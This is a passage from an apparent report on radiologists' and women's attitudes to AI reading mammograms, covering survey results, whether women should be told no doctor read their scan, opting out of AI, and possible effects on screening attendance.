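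### What radiologists want before they rely on AI

Jovanović and colleagues held two group discussions with 16 Serbian radiologists (nine specialists and seven trainees) in July 2024. The radiologists were cautiously positive about AI and thought it could act as one of the readers under supervision, or alert them to findings they might overlook when tired or rushed. One thought triage might suit AI well, because it is easier to train software to dismiss normal scans than to identify an abnormality.

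To trust AI, they wanted scientific validation, assessment by an independent body and their own tests on thousands of mammograms. One worried that the assessors might be corrupt. Even if AI met all their conditions, they would put their own opinion first, and one said she "wouldn't sign the AI results".

Under decision support, radiologists can sensibly test the software themselves to judge how far to rely on it. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms with it will see many false marks and learn what tends to cause them. But she would learn almost nothing about whether the software can safely rule out cancer without a human reader. Those mammograms would contain about 30 cancers, and if 3% of cancers score below the threshold, she would expect to see one such cancer or none, so her experience could convince her that the software never misses any. For autonomous triage, radiologists have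 to rely on pooled results from many sites, and that requires the independent assessment they also asked for.

### Women's views of helpers, second readers and triage

In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2025), Pearce, Carter and colleagues surveyed 802 Australians aged 40 to 74, two-thirds of whom had been screened before. Each person chose ten times between two imaginary screening programmes, which differed in the AI's role, accuracy and ownership, among other features. From these choices, the researchers calculated how much each feature mattered and how much sooner results would have to arrive to make up for it.

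| The AI's role, as the survey described it | Effect on preference | How much sooner results would have to come |
|---|---|---|
| "Two specialists who each have access to the AI results" | 0 (comparison) | – |
| "One specialist and one AI" | −0.30 | 10 days |
| "AI as triage", with specialists examining only women not at "very low risk" | −0.63 | 21 days |
| "AI only" | −1.15 | about 38 days |

Australian women wait about two weeks for their results, so no programme could deliver them 21 days sooner. Better accuracy would not quite make up for triage either. Replacing an AI more accurate than 75% of radiologists with one more accurate than all of them was worth about 0.55. Ownership mattered more than triage. People preferred an AI owned by the Australian health department to one run for profit by a foreign company, by 0.84. This fits the idea that people judge the institutions behind the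 software as well as the software.

Respondents were deeply divided, which the averages do not show. The 40% who cared most about accuracy had no clear objection to triage or even to AI alone, but 42% were strongly against AI and the remaining 18% had concerns. The survey did not tell people how many cancers triage would miss, so their answers reflect their views on triage in general rather than on a particular threshold.

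Singh, Crean and colleagues (2026) analysed questionnaires from 1,534 patients at an Irish breast clinic and found them similarly wary of AI on its own (*Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*).

| | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist and an AI tool both read my mammogram | 61% | 12.9% |
| An AI tool is the only reader of my mammogram | 10.4% | 66.9% |

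Two-thirds of respondents (66.1%) would still prefer a radiologist even if AI were more accurate. This is hard to reconcile with Mainz's view that people care mostly about accuracy and consistency. Respondents may have wanted something else from a radiologist, such as an explanation, or may not have believed that AI could be more accurate. If a radiologist and AI both read a mammogram and got it wrong, 73.7% would hold both the radiologist and the software developer accountable.

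These patients were not attending for routine screening. Half had come about a symptom, and others had a personal or family history of breast cancer. Vara's certificate excludes women with symptoms, so many of these patients could not have had their scans cleared that way. The question about AI as the only reader also covered every mammogram, including suspicious ones, so someone could reasonably object to that and still accept triage of the lowest-risk scans.

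A smaller survey, *Patient and Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (2026), did ask about triage. Of its 120 respondents, who were patients and members of the public, half accepted AI-assisted reading alongside clinicians and 44.5% accepted "AI-assisted triage". The gap is small, but the phrase could mean prioritisation rather than autonomous triage.

Attitudes also differ between countries. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* (2025), an Australian interview study, reviews earlier surveys and describes strong support in Sweden for AI that decides alone, though even there people trusted a doctor and AI together most. Support for AI deciding alone was lower in Britain, the Netherlands and Italy.

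### The reasons women gave

Discussion groups help to explain these preferences. In *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?*, Popic, Marinovich and colleagues (2025) showed 40 Australian women three short videos about screening, AI and the evidence available in 2022. The women then met in eight groups to compare four ways of using AI.

All of them rejected AI alone. They split over the other three:

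- **Decision support.** Supporters liked it because two radiologists would still read every mammogram. Critics feared that the AI would undermine the radiologists' independent judgement, cause more false alarms and do nothing about the shortage of radiologists.
- **Replacing one reader.** Supporters saw a fair compromise, with at least one person reading every scan. Others thought AI should not make any independent decision unless it was 100% accurate.
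- **Triage.** Some women wanted radiologists to concentrate on difficult scans and liked the idea of a cautious, adjustable threshold. Others insisted that a person should decide on every mammogram, and a few called triage "sci-fi".

The evidence persuaded women who were already open to triage, but not those who thought a person should read every mammogram. Some suggested that radiologists review a sample of the scans the software had cleared. Even an audit too small to detect a rise in missed cancers might reassure some women that people were still checking the software.

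The participants in these groups were younger and better educated than Australian women of screening age in general, and MASAI had not yet reported results. Still, they had time to learn about the options before giving an opinion, and they were divided over triage, which suggests that not everyone opposes it once they understand it.

The Serbian women were more sceptical. Jovanović and colleagues held two discussions with 17 women aged 50 to 69, about half of whom had had a mammogram. Most would not trust a reading by AI. One said that every machine breaks down, and others valued a doctor's empathy. A few would accept a doctor and AI together if the doctor had the last word, and one of these wanted to know the background of the radiologist who corrected the AI. Many of their complaints were about the health system's long waits and unreliable equipment. Women who doubt that a programme can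 keep its X-ray machines working have little reason to believe it will monitor an AI system well.

### Should women be told that nobody read the scan?

A programme might be tempted not to tell women that no doctor had looked at their scan. It could argue that women know little about how radiologists read scans now and attend anyway. Only 21% of the Australians whom Pearce and colleagues surveyed knew about double reading with arbitration. Telling women might also frighten them over a very small difference in risk.

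Baier writes that proper trust should survive both parties becoming aware of it. This is a reason to tell women when no doctor has seen their images. If a woman trusts her result only because she assumes that a doctor saw the image, the programme is benefiting from a mistake it could easily correct. In Europe, data protection law might require her explicit consent anyway.

Disclosure should include numbers, because a woman can't judge her risk from "a computer checked your scan". In the invented programme, about one in 3,300 women with a cleared scan has a cancer. If radiologists read those scans, about one in 8,600 would have a missed cancer. The programme could publish both figures, with the margin of uncertainty, and say who is responsible for checking them. Women could then see that radiologists miss cancers too. Only 19% of the Australians knew how often women are diagnosed with cancer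 in the two years after a clear result.

The invitation is the best place to explain how the images will be read, because a woman can still ask questions or choose differently at that point. The result letter should then say which kind of reading she had, and that she should see a doctor about any new lump, whatever the result.

All the attitude studies described here concern breast imaging, and their findings may not apply to lung screening. In England, the health check before the lung scan gives staff a chance to explain in person how AI is used, but the explanation would be harder because it must also cover incidental findings.

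### Could women ask for a human reading?

Some of the women in the discussion groups wanted to be able to opt out of AI. EDITH, the British trial, already allows this.

The same option would be practical under autonomous triage. Reading all 60,000 low-risk scans twice, at 25 seconds per reading, takes about 830 hours a year. If 42% of the women asked for human readers, the share strongly against AI in the Australian survey, radiologists would spend about 350 hours on their low-risk scans, and the programme would still save more than half of the 830 hours.

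Fairness is a harder problem than cost. In the Irish survey, people with more education were more likely to object to AI as the only reader. If they were also more likely to opt out, radiologists would find a few extra cancers mainly among better-educated women. Asking every woman for her choice when she books would be fairer than leaving her to find the option in a leaflet. The default also matters, because many people will not answer. A programme that uses AI unless a woman objects will save far more time than one that uses it only if she agrees, but it will also clear the scans of women who never noticed they had a choice.

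A programme could also let women ask for a human reading after they learn that the software has cleared their scan. Only those who were still worried would need to ask, but they would have to decide, while anxious, whether to believe the normal result the programme had just given them.

### What could happen to attendance?

A fall in attendance could easily do more harm than leaving some scans unread by radiologists. In the invented programme, triage misses 11 cancers that radiologists would have found. If 2% of the 100,000 women stopped coming, about 12 women with cancer would go unscreened. Radiologists with the same sensitivity as the American ones described earlier would have found about 10 of those cancers.

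Pearce and colleagues estimate that using AI in ways the public dislikes could cut participation by up to 22%. In the invented programme, that would leave about 130 women with cancer unscreened. But the three scenarios they set out to model involve AI as a helper or a second reader, not triage. People who say in a survey that they would stay away may also come anyway, and the researchers note that few women have dropped out of trials of AI in screening. In MASAI, though, at least one radiologist read every scan, so its low dropout rate is weak evidence about autonomous triage.

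Attendance could also fall if a programme has too few radiologists and women wait longer for appointments or results. Most women in the Australian discussion groups accepted the shortage of radiologists as a reason to introduce AI, although some suspected the real aim was to cut costs. A programme that uses triage to shorten waiting times could show women this benefit.

The hardest test of trust would come after a missed cancer made the news. Baier observes that people notice trust as they notice air, when it becomes scarce or polluted. If one radiologist has made a serious mistake, a programme can review her other readings and reassure everyone else, but if the software is at fault, every woman whose scan it cleared has reason to worry. After a month-long fault, the invented programme would have to tell about 5,000 women that radiologists were now looking at their scans. Those who had not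 known from the start that software cleared them would learn both of the fault and that no one had looked the first time, and they might reasonably wonder what else the programme had not told them.
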